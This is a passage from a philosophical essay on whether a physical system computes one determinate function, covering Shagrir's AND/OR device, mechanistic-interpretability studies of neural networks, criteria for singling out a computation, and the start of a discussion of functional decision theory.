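Someone who accepts Chalmers's requirements can avoid this form of the dilemma. The brain would then implement at most a modest number of computations with the right parts and transitions, and we have no reason to think that most of them would be incoherent. But it might still implement two that are equally orderly, like the AND and OR gates in Shagrir's device. A thinker whose brain ran both could not use the consistency of its thoughts to tell which one it was.

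## What tests on neural networks show

Shagrir designed his device to be ambiguous, so we can't learn from it whether ambiguity also arises in systems that nobody built to be ambiguous. Trained neural networks are a fairer test. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the total to get its *activation*. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers. People decide what the inputs and outputs stand for, but nobody chooses the steps in between.

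Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find which algorithm a trained network uses. They can read every weight, set any activation to any value and repeat an experiment exactly, none of which is possible with a brain. If the network is small enough, a computer can also list every candidate algorithm up to a certain size and test them all.

### Two ways to search a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They asked whether only one algorithm, in only one part of this network, meets the field's usual standards, and they tried both strategies that researchers use.

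One strategy is to find where in the network a computation happens, then work out what it is. A *circuit* is a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running what was left. They counted a circuit as perfect if it still computed XOR without error. They then tried to read each neuron in a perfect circuit as a logic gate, by choosing a threshold above which an activation counts as 1. A reading is acceptable if it meets the commuting condition, meaning that the neurons' labels always follow from one another as the gates require.

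The other strategy starts with an algorithm. One algorithm for XOR, for example, computes OR and NAND (which is 1 unless both inputs are 1) and then takes the AND of the two results. The researcher looks for a neuron that corresponds to NAND and tests it with an *interchange intervention*. She runs the network on one input, the source, and records the neuron's activation. She then runs the network on another input, the base, with the neuron set to the recorded value. Suppose the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 1). In the algorithm, the base gives OR = 1 and NAND = 0, so the output is 0. The source gives NAND = 1, and putting this value into the base run changes the output to 1. If the neuron corresponds to NAND, the network's output should also change to 1.

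*Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the proportion of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. For one intermediate variable and $n$ possible inputs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{b,\,s} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N(b \leftarrow s) = A(b \leftarrow s)\,\big],$$

where $N(b \leftarrow s)$ and $A(b \leftarrow s)$ are the outputs of the network and the algorithm on base $b$ after the swap from source $s$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if they are equal and 0 if not. XOR has four inputs and so 16 pairs. A neuron that fails on two of them scores 0.875. A mapping from the algorithm's variables to neurons is perfect if every variable scores 1.

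Both strategies gave many answers. The first produced 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 acceptable readings each, or about 45,500 in all. For the second, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network and found perfect mappings for both, 159 in total, not counting any mapping that another included.

### How much the descriptions disagree

Two correct descriptions of a network may belong to different levels, as when one researcher describes the function it computes and another its individual gates. Méloux and colleagues excluded such differences, so their counts cover only competing explanations at one level. They fixed the behaviour to explain and the method of simplifying it, and called two explanations incompatible if they gave different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

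Rivals in this sense don't always contradict each other, however. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, with the thresholds. A neuron in its first layer turns out to be very like Shagrir's device:

| Inputs | Activation | 1 means "above −0.003" | 1 means "above 0.321" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | Between the two | 1 | 0 |
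| 0, 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |

With the lower threshold, the neuron is a NAND gate. With the higher one, it is a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 0. Nobody designed the neuron to be ambiguous. We can combine the two readings by treating the neuron as having three levels, as we did with AND and OR.

A neighbouring neuron has the same ambiguity, but we can't choose the two labels separately. In all 24 readings, one neuron is NAND and the other is NOR. If both were NAND, their labelled outputs would be the same for (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the later layers couldn't use them to compute XOR, which is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second.

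The list also shows that the readings disagree less than the counts suggest. The 24 readings use only six different sets of thresholds. The four readings in each set give every neuron the same label on every input, and they differ only in what a gate would do with combinations that never occur. For example, the network never produces NAND = 0 together with NOR = 1, since that would require both inputs to be 1 and both to be 0. Two readings count as different even if their gates differ only in this case. A researcher could force the two neurons into that combination, which might make it possible to reject some of the readings. Putnam's labelling of the rock also left open what would happen in cases that never occur.

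The search that starts with algorithms has a similar weakness. In the second network, 4 of the 56 candidate formulas for XOR had perfect mappings. One is the formula with OR and NAND, and another uses NOR and AND:

$$(A \lor B) \land \neg(A \land B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\big(\neg(A \lor B) \lor (A \land B)\big).$$

These two formulas are the same calculation with 0 and 1 swapped at both intermediate steps, and they map onto the same neurons. The other two repeat a step unnecessarily. All four are arguably one algorithm, although some of its steps fit in more than one place in the network. So there is some real ambiguity in how we should group this network's activations, but it leaves far fewer readings than the total of 114,230 that Méloux and colleagues found in its 59 perfect circuits.

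### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with many networks, varying the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid reading or mapping. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The researchers searched only for circuits that omit more than 30% of the network, so a complete search would find more.

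They also trained networks with three neurons per layer to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of descriptions fell as gates were added, up to four, but did not change significantly after that. Longer training reduced the number only slightly, and some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several descriptions.

A complete search is impossible in a larger network, but researchers can still look for counterexamples. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s and examined its last few layers separately. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced what those layers do. Each forms a circuit for the full network when combined with either the complete earlier layers or any working circuit within them, so the full network also has at least 3,209 circuits.

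They admit that these are toy networks on toy tasks, very different from large language models, and that the problem might disappear at larger scales. But they think anyone who expects this should explain why. They also point out that IIA is weaker than causal abstraction, which requires an account of every part of the network. IIA lets a researcher ignore parts without showing they are irrelevant.

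### When the map is unrestricted

These searches mostly tied each logic gate to a single neuron. In larger networks, a concept is often spread over many neurons, and one neuron may contribute to several concepts. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and look for each variable of the algorithm in its own set of coordinates. To intervene, they apply the map, change some of the coordinates, and convert the result back into activations.

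Because the map is reversible, it loses no information about the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), a study of this kind of translation, shows that we can carry an abstraction of a network over to the translated version. But we can't tell from agreement about interventions where in the network each abstract variable is.

Most researchers allow only linear alignment maps, such as rotations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens without it. They prove that any network can then be mapped to any algorithm for the task it solves. Their theorem has five assumptions:

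1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
2. No two inputs lead to the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a map that gives each state a different number in every coordinate. There are enough numbers because the inputs are countable, so ordinary runs and swaps produce only countably many states at a layer, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. Any one coordinate therefore identifies the whole state, and anyone who knows the algorithm can look up the value of any of its variables from that coordinate.

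This makes the algorithm's variables readable, but interventions must also have the right effects. In the XOR example, the researcher combines the NAND coordinate from (0, 1) with the remaining coordinates from (1, 1). No ordinary run produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any unused activations. The proof maps this combination to activations that lead to an output of 1, as the algorithm requires. It does the same for every other combination, and the third assumption ensures that suitable activations exist. The alignment map thus contains a list of the right answers, much like the decoders in Stoica's argument.

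The theorem covers only interventions that use values from actual inputs, or from earlier interventions of the same kind, which are the ones researchers usually test. Because of the fifth assumption, only the choice between algorithms for the same function becomes arbitrary. A network that computes XOR still can't be mapped to an algorithm for AND if we keep the meanings of its inputs and outputs fixed.

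A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find something and Kristi gives it to somebody. The right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

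With non-linear maps, accuracy was 100% even on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. This result goes beyond the theorem, since such models don't solve the task. The map must have supplied much of the ability that the test seemed to show in the model. A further experiment supports this interpretation. The maps generalised to new sentences when the names had appeared in their training data, but accuracy was low when the names were new.

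### The non-linear representation dilemma

A researcher could go back to linear maps, which can't memorise nearly as much. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps had low accuracy early in training and approached 100% only once the model had learned the task, whereas the most complex map scored nearly 100% throughout. The linear result looks more informative because it depends on what the model can do.

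But a linear map finds only what the network encodes linearly. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to recognize when two pairs of items are either both matched or both unmatched. Linear maps located the variables for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" in the early layers, but did much worse in the third. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly in all three. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the variables were still there in a non-linear form or the map had reconstructed them.

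Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If alignment maps are unrestricted, the test can't show which algorithm a network uses. Restricting them makes the result depend on an assumption about how networks encode information, which the test can't justify. They would choose linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, though they admit they have no principled way to do this.

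How much the dilemma matters in practice depends on how often networks encode variables non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear encodings, but reports no known case of a causal variable encoded this way in a pretrained large language model. If such variables are rare, linear maps will miss little.

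Tests that use linear maps can still find variables that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can link causally unrelated features of a network so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its tasks, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Plain rotations carry less of this risk than more flexible linear maps, but they fail on tasks that need the flexibility. So requiring the maps to be linear avoids the complete triviality described by the theorem, but it doesn't guarantee that a good score reflects the network's own computation.

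### Different algorithms for different inputs

If 70% of the interchange interventions used to test an algorithm against a network succeed, the algorithm might be mostly right or thoroughly misleading. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) consider a third possibility, that it is right for some inputs and wrong for others.

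Researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ from 1 to 10. At each layer they looked for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair, and the total. Up to layer 4, they could locate each number separately. At layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, several models of the computation fitted partially. $X + Y$ fitted best of the partial sums, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and has not yet seen $Z$ when it processes $Y$.

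Some of these descriptions can be true of the same run at different layers, such as "the numbers are still separate" and "the total is ready". But adding $X$ and $Y$ first and adding $Y$ and $Z$ first are conflicting accounts of the same step. Pîslar and colleagues remove the conflict by assigning different inputs to different accounts. For example, a combined model might add $X$ and $Y$ first when $X$ is at most 3, and $Y$ and $Z$ first when $X$ is between 4 and 6. Inputs that fit no account go to a trivial model, which specifies only the total, not how the network computed it.

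This creates a trade-off between *faithfulness*, measured by IIA, and *strength*, the proportion of inputs assigned to a non-trivial model. The trivial model is always faithful but has no strength. Another task used 64 logical expressions, such as ¬(¬X ∧ Y), which can be evaluated from the inside out or first rewritten as X ∨ ¬Y. When the required faithfulness was 100%, single models covered about half the expressions or fewer, whereas one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At 80%, both single and combined models covered all of them.

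The combined model was bound to cover at least as many inputs as its best member, because the procedure first assigns inputs to the best single model and then looks for other models to handle the rest. But the size of the gain suggests that asking for one algorithm for all inputs can be a mistake. The combined model still doesn't remove the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found, because two rival accounts may both be perfectly faithful on the same inputs.

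### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sometimes we only need to know whether two networks use the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine this without identifying the algorithm. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their test, Congruity, starts by making variants of each network. It alters parts that don't affect the behaviour, so each variant should keep the original's interpretation. It then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should win only about half the time. With $n$ rounds of two comparisons each, and $s$ wins for the variants, the score is

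$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

Over 20 rounds, 20 wins out of 40 give a score of 1, 30 wins give 0.5, and 40 wins give 0.

To calibrate the test on networks with known algorithms, Sun and Toneva devised six ways to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list, and the other two count to detect duplicates. They made 100 networks for each method. Pairs of networks with the same method had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

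All 600 networks produce nearly the same outputs from the same inputs, 400 of them sort, and each group of 100 sorts or counts in its own way. These descriptions are compatible because they belong to different levels. Sorting and counting, however, are rival accounts at the same level, and the test separates them well. Sun and Toneva accept that an interpretation depends on the chosen level, and argue that equivalence breaks down unless a level is chosen.

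They also applied the test to language models completing sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models another. The average score was 0.73 for pairs of models within one family, 0.92 for pairs within the other, and 0.13 for pairs from different families. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

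The test measures how well a linear function can map one network's activations to the other's, so it may misjudge networks that encode the same variables non-linearly. It also depends on correctly identifying the parts that don't matter. Even if it worked perfectly, it would show only that two networks have the same interpretations. Two copies of Shagrir's device would pass whether we called them both AND gates or both OR gates.

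## Proposals for singling out one computation

Both AND and OR pass every test so far as descriptions of Shagrir's device. Anyone who thinks the device runs only one of them has to add a criterion. Philosophers have looked for this criterion in the device's physical structure, its surroundings, what its states represent, its purpose and its user. Another approach is to prefer the simplest labelling.

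### Physical structure

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation without representation*, thinks that what a device computes depends only on its components, what each one does, and how they interact. The nine-row table of voltages covers all of this for Shagrir's device, so Dewhurst treats AND and OR as two labels for the same computation. He agrees with Shagrir that nothing settles which logic gate the device is until its states have meanings, but he doesn't think this is a question about computation.

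If a computation is defined by particular voltages, a copy of the device that runs at twice the voltage computes something else. The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo, who shares much of Dewhurst's approach, avoids this result by defining the computation by the pattern of levels instead. Any system whose levels follow the same nine-row table then runs the same computation, whatever it is made of. Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, also argue that a mechanistic account can treat an electrical machine and a hydraulic one as equivalent.

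Shagrir objects that Coelho Mollo's account still distinguishes computations too finely. Suppose a factory makes sensors that all detect their targets by computing AND, and an engineer later finds that some of them have a third voltage level. On this account, the two kinds of sensor never ran the same computation. Coelho Mollo accepts this, because a three-level sensor can carry out more logical functions than a two-level one. But the engineer might then find that some sensors also respond differently to inputs of 0 to 1 volt and 1.5 to 3 volts, which would give them a fourth level and another computation. The values in an analogue machine can be divided in many more ways, so perhaps no two such machines would compute the same thing.

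Dewhurst replies that no two physical objects are alike in every respect, but a physicist can still treat a wooden bar and a metal bar as equivalent when only their temperature matters. Experts on sensors could likewise pick out the properties that matter and ignore the rest. Shagrir answers that the physicist has many physical properties to choose from, whereas Dewhurst allows each sensor only one computational property, its complete table. If the tables differ, the sensors share no computational property for the experts to pick out. If the experts may pick out AND, then AND is also a computational property, which contradicts Dewhurst's restriction to complete tables.

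Shagrir also appeals to scientific practice. To explain how a system detects edges, vision scientists name a mathematical function that it computes from the pattern of light. They keep this explanation even when they find that the system's parts make finer distinctions. This is a good reason to allow coarser computations as well as the complete table, but not to reject the table, which is the common refinement of the AND and OR descriptions.

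### The surroundings

Piccinini (2008), in *Computation without Representation*, argues that a system's functional properties determine what it computes, and that we can specify those properties by explaining how the mechanism works, without mentioning meaning. He allows that the system's immediate surroundings can help determine what it computes. These might be a computer's keyboard and screen, or an animal's sense organs and muscles.

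Suppose Shagrir's device controls a robot arm. If the arm moves when the output is High and stays still when it is Medium or Low, then Medium and Low have the same effect, which favours AND. But Shagrir points out that the arm might make a large movement on High, a medium one on Medium and none on Low. The device is then an AND gate if only large movements count and an OR gate if medium ones count too, so the choice of how to group the voltages becomes a choice of how to group the arm's movements. Considering the effects of those movements may only raise the same choice again. A large movement might reach an apple that a medium one doesn't, but a medium one might reach a small apple.

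*Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024) describes Piccinini's answer to such cases. He thinks computing systems usually perform their *maximal task*, which uses every functional distinction among their inputs and outputs. The arm responds differently to all three levels, so the device computes the three-level function. Someone who wanted only an AND gate would have had no reason to build such an elaborate device.

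Fresco and colleagues reply that real systems often have unused capacity. A processor's arithmetic unit has extra inputs that select its operation, so in many contexts it doesn't perform its maximal task. Natural selection doesn't guarantee efficient designs either. The surroundings can therefore determine which computation the system performs when they contain their own threshold, as with the arm that moves only on High. When they preserve all three levels, they can at best support the three-level table.

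### What the states represent

Shagrir's own proposal is the *semantic view*, which holds that what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. His main argument has four steps:

1. A physical system may implement several automata at once.
2. When we classify systems by what they compute, we may go by one of these automata in one context and by another in a different context.
3. Something must therefore determine which automaton counts in a given context.
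4. At least part of what determines it is the content of the system's states, meaning what they represent.

If Low and Medium both represent zero and High represents one, the device computes AND. If Low represents zero and both Medium and High represent one, it computes OR. But Shagrir thinks some changes of content leave the computation the same. An example is a change in which Low and Medium go from representing green to representing apples, and High goes from representing red to representing oranges. Low and Medium still share one content, and High still has another.

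Content may therefore determine how to group the voltages without determining which logic gate the device is. Suppose Low and Medium represent apples and High represents oranges. If oranges count as 1, the device is an AND gate, but if apples count as 1, it is an OR gate, and what the voltages represent doesn't determine which to call 1. Fresco and colleagues note that this kind of ambiguity remains even after we fix the grouping. Shagrir could reply that the two gates are then one computation under different names, but we could no longer use the semantic view to choose between AND and OR as such.

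Piccinini accepts the first three steps of the argument but rejects the fourth, because he thinks that facts about function can single out the computation without appeal to content. Shagrir replies with a case in which function and content single out different computations. Medium and High outputs represent oranges and Low represents apples, but the arm moves only on High. We need the OR description to explain how the device sorts fruit, although the arm's behaviour supports the AND description. Shagrir concludes that content sometimes determines what a system computes. But he also grants that AND might explain the arm's movement, so the example seems to show only that the two descriptions explain different things about the same device.

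A more general objection is that the semantic view may be circular. Many philosophers hope to explain what a brain state represents partly by what the brain computes. If what it computes depends on what its states represent, each explanation presupposes the other. Shagrir replies that a theory can use both notions as long as it explains the content of computational states in terms that are neither mental nor semantic. This reply is consistent, but it makes the criterion only as clear as the theory of content it relies on.

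### What the device is for

The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function, because it helps explain why animals have hearts, and the noise is a side effect. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf use such functions, which they call *teleofunctions*, to decide what a system computes. They start with the system itself and its most immediate effects. They consider more remote effects and the wider environment only if several computations are still possible.

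Their main example is an imaginary plankton with two light sensors, each of which registers no light, dim light or bright light. The plankton swims upwards if both sensors register bright light, drifts if both register no light, and swims sideways otherwise. Its behaviour follows the same table as Shagrir's device, with light levels as inputs and movements as outputs.

The system computes AND if this behaviour helped the plankton's ancestors to survive because swimming upwards in bright light took them to food near the surface. In that case, the important difference is between swimming upwards and doing anything else. The system computes OR if the behaviour helped because any light made them move away from others of their species, which competed for the same food. The important difference is then between moving and drifting. For an artificial device, the answer would presumably depend on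 why somebody built or kept it.

This criterion can leave more than one computation. In another version of the example, the plankton has two further parts that use the system's output. One responds only to the signal for swimming upwards, and the other to the signal for any movement. Fresco and colleagues conclude that if the plankton acquired both parts over its history because both responses were useful, the system computes both AND and OR. They regard this as resolving the indeterminacy, because there is a fact about which computations the system performs, even if there are two.

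One objection is that the proposal amounts to the semantic view, because the most popular scientific theories of content also rely on functions. Fresco and colleagues reply that hearts, legs and wings have functions but don't represent anything. Most theories of content require something besides having a function, such as a sender and a receiver, or an ability to track the same object through different cues.

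Another problem is that physically identical systems can have different computational functions if their histories differ. A plankton might evolve only the part that uses AND, then by chance gain an exact duplicate of the part that uses OR. It would then be physically identical to a plankton that evolved both parts. Fresco and colleagues accept that the first plankton's visual system would have the function of computing AND but not OR, though it could acquire the second function if using OR kept helping the animal. They also consider plankton that move to a new region where nothing uses the system's output. The system then stops computing altogether, although nothing inside it has changed.

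A biologist who wants to know why the plankton has this visual system may find these results acceptable. But two physically identical plankton will respond the same way to every intervention, so the difference in what they compute does not affect what either does next.

### Who is using it

Someone with a pocket calculator turns a sum into key presses, lets the calculator run and reads a number off the screen. *Abstraction/Representation theory*, which Horsman, Stepney, Wagner and Kendon introduced in 2014, takes this to be the general form of physical computing. Fletcher (2018), in *Computers in Abstraction/Representation Theory*, sets out the steps. Suppose a user wants the value of a function $f$ for an input $c$. The user encodes the problem in terms of an abstract model of the device ($E$), puts the device into the corresponding physical state ($\tilde{R}$) and lets it run ($H$). The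 user then measures the device and represents the result in the model ($R$), and decodes the answer ($D$). The procedure is reliable if, for every input $c$,

$$D\big(R(H(\tilde{R}(E(c))))\big) \approx f(c).$$

The equation is another version of the commuting square, but the theory also requires somebody to carry out the steps. A system that nobody uses therefore does not compute, even if it would have worked well.

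One user of Shagrir's device can set the inputs to High and Low to find the value of 1 AND 0, while another reads the same output as the value of 1 OR 0. The same physical event then serves as two computations. So the theory singles out one computation for each user, but not for the device alone.

The theory does not require users to be human or even conscious, and Fletcher thinks it needs some restriction. If a physical system can count as its own user and has enough states, some encoding will match those states to almost any problem, so the system could compute almost anything. Dehghani and Caterina (2023), in *Physical Computing*, also warn that the theory may be as permissive as Putnam's account of the rock. They suggest requiring the map from physical states to abstract ones and the map back to undo each other exactly. Taken strictly, this would exclude both AND and OR, since either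 label can stand for two voltages and we couldn't tell which from the label alone. They also suggest a weaker condition.

Fletcher's remedy is an *agential* version of the theory, in which the user must be an agent. Agents, unlike rocks, can understand the encodings and representations involved, observe the result and gather evidence that their theory of the device is reliable. The requirement also rules out encodings too complicated for the agent to grasp. Most people who use a laptop know nothing about its voltages, but Fletcher argues that the designers' knowledge is available to them in principle. The drawback is that bacteria and DNA, which supporters of the original theory had counted as computing for themselves, probably don't qualify.

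In *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo argues that theories that make computation depend on someone's explanatory perspective either collapse into theories that don't or give an implausible account of computation. But Shagrir reports that Coelho Mollo also distinguishes a system's users or designers from its observers. An outside observer can be wrong about what people built a laptop to do or what they use it for. A defender of the agential theory could say that an observer can also be wrong about whether someone is encoding or decoding, as long as there is some way to tell. It is easy to tell with a student and a calculator, but much harder with a brain, where it is unclear who the user would be.

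### Reading a process as a reasoner

We could also try to choose the description under which a system makes sense as a thinker. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), Virgo, Biehl and McGregor work out when we can consistently interpret a physical process as updating beliefs by Bayes' theorem.

Their *machine* has an internal state $y$ and receives an input $s$. It then moves to a new state $y'$ with probability $\gamma(y' \mid y, s)$. An *interpretation map* $\psi$ assigns to each internal state a set of beliefs, where $\psi(h \mid y)$ is the probability that a machine in state $y$ gives to the hypothesis that the outside world is in state $h$. The interpretation also includes a model of the world, $\kappa(h', s \mid h)$, which is the probability that a world in state $h$ moves to $h'$ and sends the machine input $s$. The beliefs and the model together imply what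 the machine expects to happen next:

$$\psi(s, h' \mid y) = \sum_h \kappa(h', s \mid h)\,\psi(h \mid y), \qquad \psi(s \mid y) = \sum_{h'} \psi(s, h' \mid y).$$

When the numbers of states and inputs are finite, the interpretation is consistent if, for all $y$, $s$, $y'$ and $h'$,

$$\psi(s, h' \mid y)\,\gamma(y' \mid y, s) = \psi(s \mid y)\,\gamma(y' \mid y, s)\,\psi(h' \mid y').$$

On the left, we draw the next input and the next state of the world together from the machine's beliefs, then feed the input to the machine. On the right, we draw only the input, feed it to the machine and then look up what the machine believes in its new state. The two procedures must give the same probabilities. If the machine can move from $y$ to $y'$ on input $s$, and it thought $s$ was possible, we can divide both sides by $\gamma(y' \mid y, s)$ and $\psi(s \mid y)$ to get

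$$\psi(h' \mid y') = \frac{\psi(s, h' \mid y)}{\psi(s \mid y)}.$$

The beliefs we assign to the new state must be the ones a perfect reasoner would reach by applying Bayes' theorem to the old beliefs and the input.

The condition excludes many interpretations, but several can satisfy it. One of the machines that Virgo and colleagues discuss counts how often each of two observations, say heads and tails, has occurred. We can read it as estimating the unknown bias of a coin. If it starts with every bias equally likely, then after 3 heads and 1 tail it assigns a probability of 4/6, or about 0.67, to heads on the next toss.

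We can also read the same machine as deciding between two equally likely coins, one that lands heads ⅔ of the time and one that lands heads ⅓ of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first coin and each tail halves them, so after 3 heads and 1 tail the odds are 4 to 1. The chance that the next toss is heads is then 0.8 × ⅔ + 0.2 × ⅓ = 0.6. The machine updates correctly after every toss under both readings, but they attribute different beliefs and predictions to it. No experiment on the machine could show that it believes the chance of heads is 0.67 rather than 0.6, because it only counts tosses under either reading.

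Shagrir's device has the same problem if it holds each output until the next inputs arrive. Suppose that in the model a new pair of inputs is drawn at each step, always with the same probabilities, and the hidden state is whether both inputs were High. A High output then stands for certainty that both were, and any other output for certainty that at least one wasn't. This interpretation is consistent and matches AND. If the hidden state is instead whether at least one input was above Low, the interpretation is equally consistent but matches OR.

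Consistency does not require the machine's beliefs to be true, since a perfect reasoner can have a false model of the world. Every machine also has a trivial interpretation, with only one hypothesis and so nothing to learn. Virgo and colleagues say that the machine's internal dynamics can't determine which consistent interpretation to choose. They leave open whether a wider context could, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected, but the teleofunctional criterion already uses these facts about purpose.

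### Simple labellings

Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, compares asking what a system computes to asking how many things are in a pile of playing cards, an example from Gottlob Frege. The answer is 52 if we mean cards and 1 if we mean packs. Having two possible answers doesn't make counting arbitrary, because we usually know which question we are answering. Similarly, Curtis-Trudel thinks that a system implements a computation only relative to a labelling. Once we fix the labelling, measurement can show whether the system implements the computation.

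Curtis-Trudel argues that we often have good reasons to choose a particular labelling. Engineers design ordinary digital circuits to have two stable levels, one near 0 volts and one at about 2 or 3 volts, so it makes sense to group voltages around those levels. Calling the higher level 1 is a convention, and some early computers did the opposite. For a brain, the labelling should fit what we know about the animal's behaviour and the brain's structure, and if several labellings fit, scientists may choose one because it is familiar or elegant. Scientists generally favour simple descriptions, but Curtis-Trudel doubts that there is any informative general rule for choosing between labellings.

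A rule based on simplicity alone would at least be definite. We could write each labelling $L$ as a program that takes a physical state and returns its label, and choose the labelling with the shortest program. The length of the shortest program for $L$ in a programming language $U$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of $L$, written $K_U(L)$.

A related rule would require the labelling to be much simpler than the computation it attributes to the system. This would exclude Putnam's rock, because a program for labelling the rock must contain a description of the automaton or a list of its states. Labelling a real computer takes only some thresholds and a list of which component stands for what, and these stay the same whichever program the computer is running. Researchers who fit maps to neural networks face a similar trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity.

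Choosing the simplest labelling doesn't help with Shagrir's device, because both of its labellings are about as simple as possible. If we count higher voltages as 1, the AND labelling is "1 if at least 7 volts" and the OR labelling is "1 if at least 4 volts". These descriptions are equally short, and changing the unit of voltage can make either one shorter than the other. In units of 7 volts, the AND threshold would be 1 and the OR threshold could be 0.5, so AND would have the shorter description. In units of 4 volts, the OR threshold would be 1 and the AND threshold would have to be a fraction such as 1.6, so the OR description would be shorter.

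Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity have a standard reply to worries about the choice of language. For any two general-purpose languages $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c_{UV}$ such that

$$|K_U(L) - K_V(L)| \le c_{UV} \quad \text{for every labelling } L.$$

The constant is at most the length of the longer of the two programs that translate between the languages. If one labelling is millions of symbols longer than another, the shorter one will be simpler in any reasonable language. But the AND and OR labellings differ by only one or two symbols, far less than the length of a translator, so the theorem allows the choice between them to depend on the language.

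### Applying the criteria to oneself

Suppose a robot whose decision circuit ends in Shagrir's device wants to know what that device computes. It could measure the device's voltages and write down the nine-row table. That would be enough on Dewhurst's or Coelho Mollo's account, though the robot would have to decide how finely to measure. It could also trace the wires to its arm, as Piccinini suggests, and check whether the arm responds differently to Medium and Low.

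On the semantic view, what a system computes depends on what its states represent, which can depend on facts further outside the system. Shagrir imagines moving a sensor from a visual task to an auditory one. Nothing inside the sensor changes, but its states now have different contents, so it computes something different. A robot that examined only its own circuits could not detect such a change. It could study its environment, but to describe what it found, it would have to assume what some of its own states represent.

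The robot has to know its history to apply the teleofunctional criterion. Normally it could consult its designers or their records. But a physical duplicate that came together by chance would have the same apparent memories of being designed, and would reach the same conclusion about its function by the same reasoning. It would be wrong, because nobody designed it. So on this view the robot can have good evidence about what it computes, but not from introspection alone.

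If a person uses the robot as a calculator, the robot can ask that person how they encode their questions and decode its answers. Without a human user, the robot would have to be its own user. Fletcher's agential theory might allow this for a spare circuit that the robot can set, run and read. The decision circuit is a harder case, because the robot's encoding and decoding are also physical processes in its own circuits, and we can ask what those processes compute. If answering that always requires another user, the result is an infinite regress.

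The robot could interpret itself as a Bayesian reasoner, or look for the simplest labelling of its circuits, without knowing anything about a designer, a user or its past. The Bayesian method may leave it with several consistent interpretations. To find the simplest labelling, it has to choose a language in which to measure simplicity, and the natural choice is the language it thinks in. But it would already need a labelling of its circuits to identify that language.

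## Which computation a decision-maker should take as its own

A robot that doesn't know whether its decision circuit computes AND or OR can still act, because the same voltages reach its arm either way. But if it follows a decision theory in which the right action depends on which other things compute the same function, it has to know which function it computes before it can choose.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed one such theory, *functional decision theory*. In this theory, an agent is one instance of a decision function that may have other instances elsewhere, and the agent should consider what would follow if that function output each available option.

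### Choosing for every instance

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein illustrate functional decision theory with a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. The two are in separate rooms, know the same things, and must each cooperate or defect. From best to worst, each ranks the outcomes as defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. A functional decision theorist reasons that whichever action her decision function output, her twin's would output too, because it is the same function or very close to it. She prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so she cooperates.

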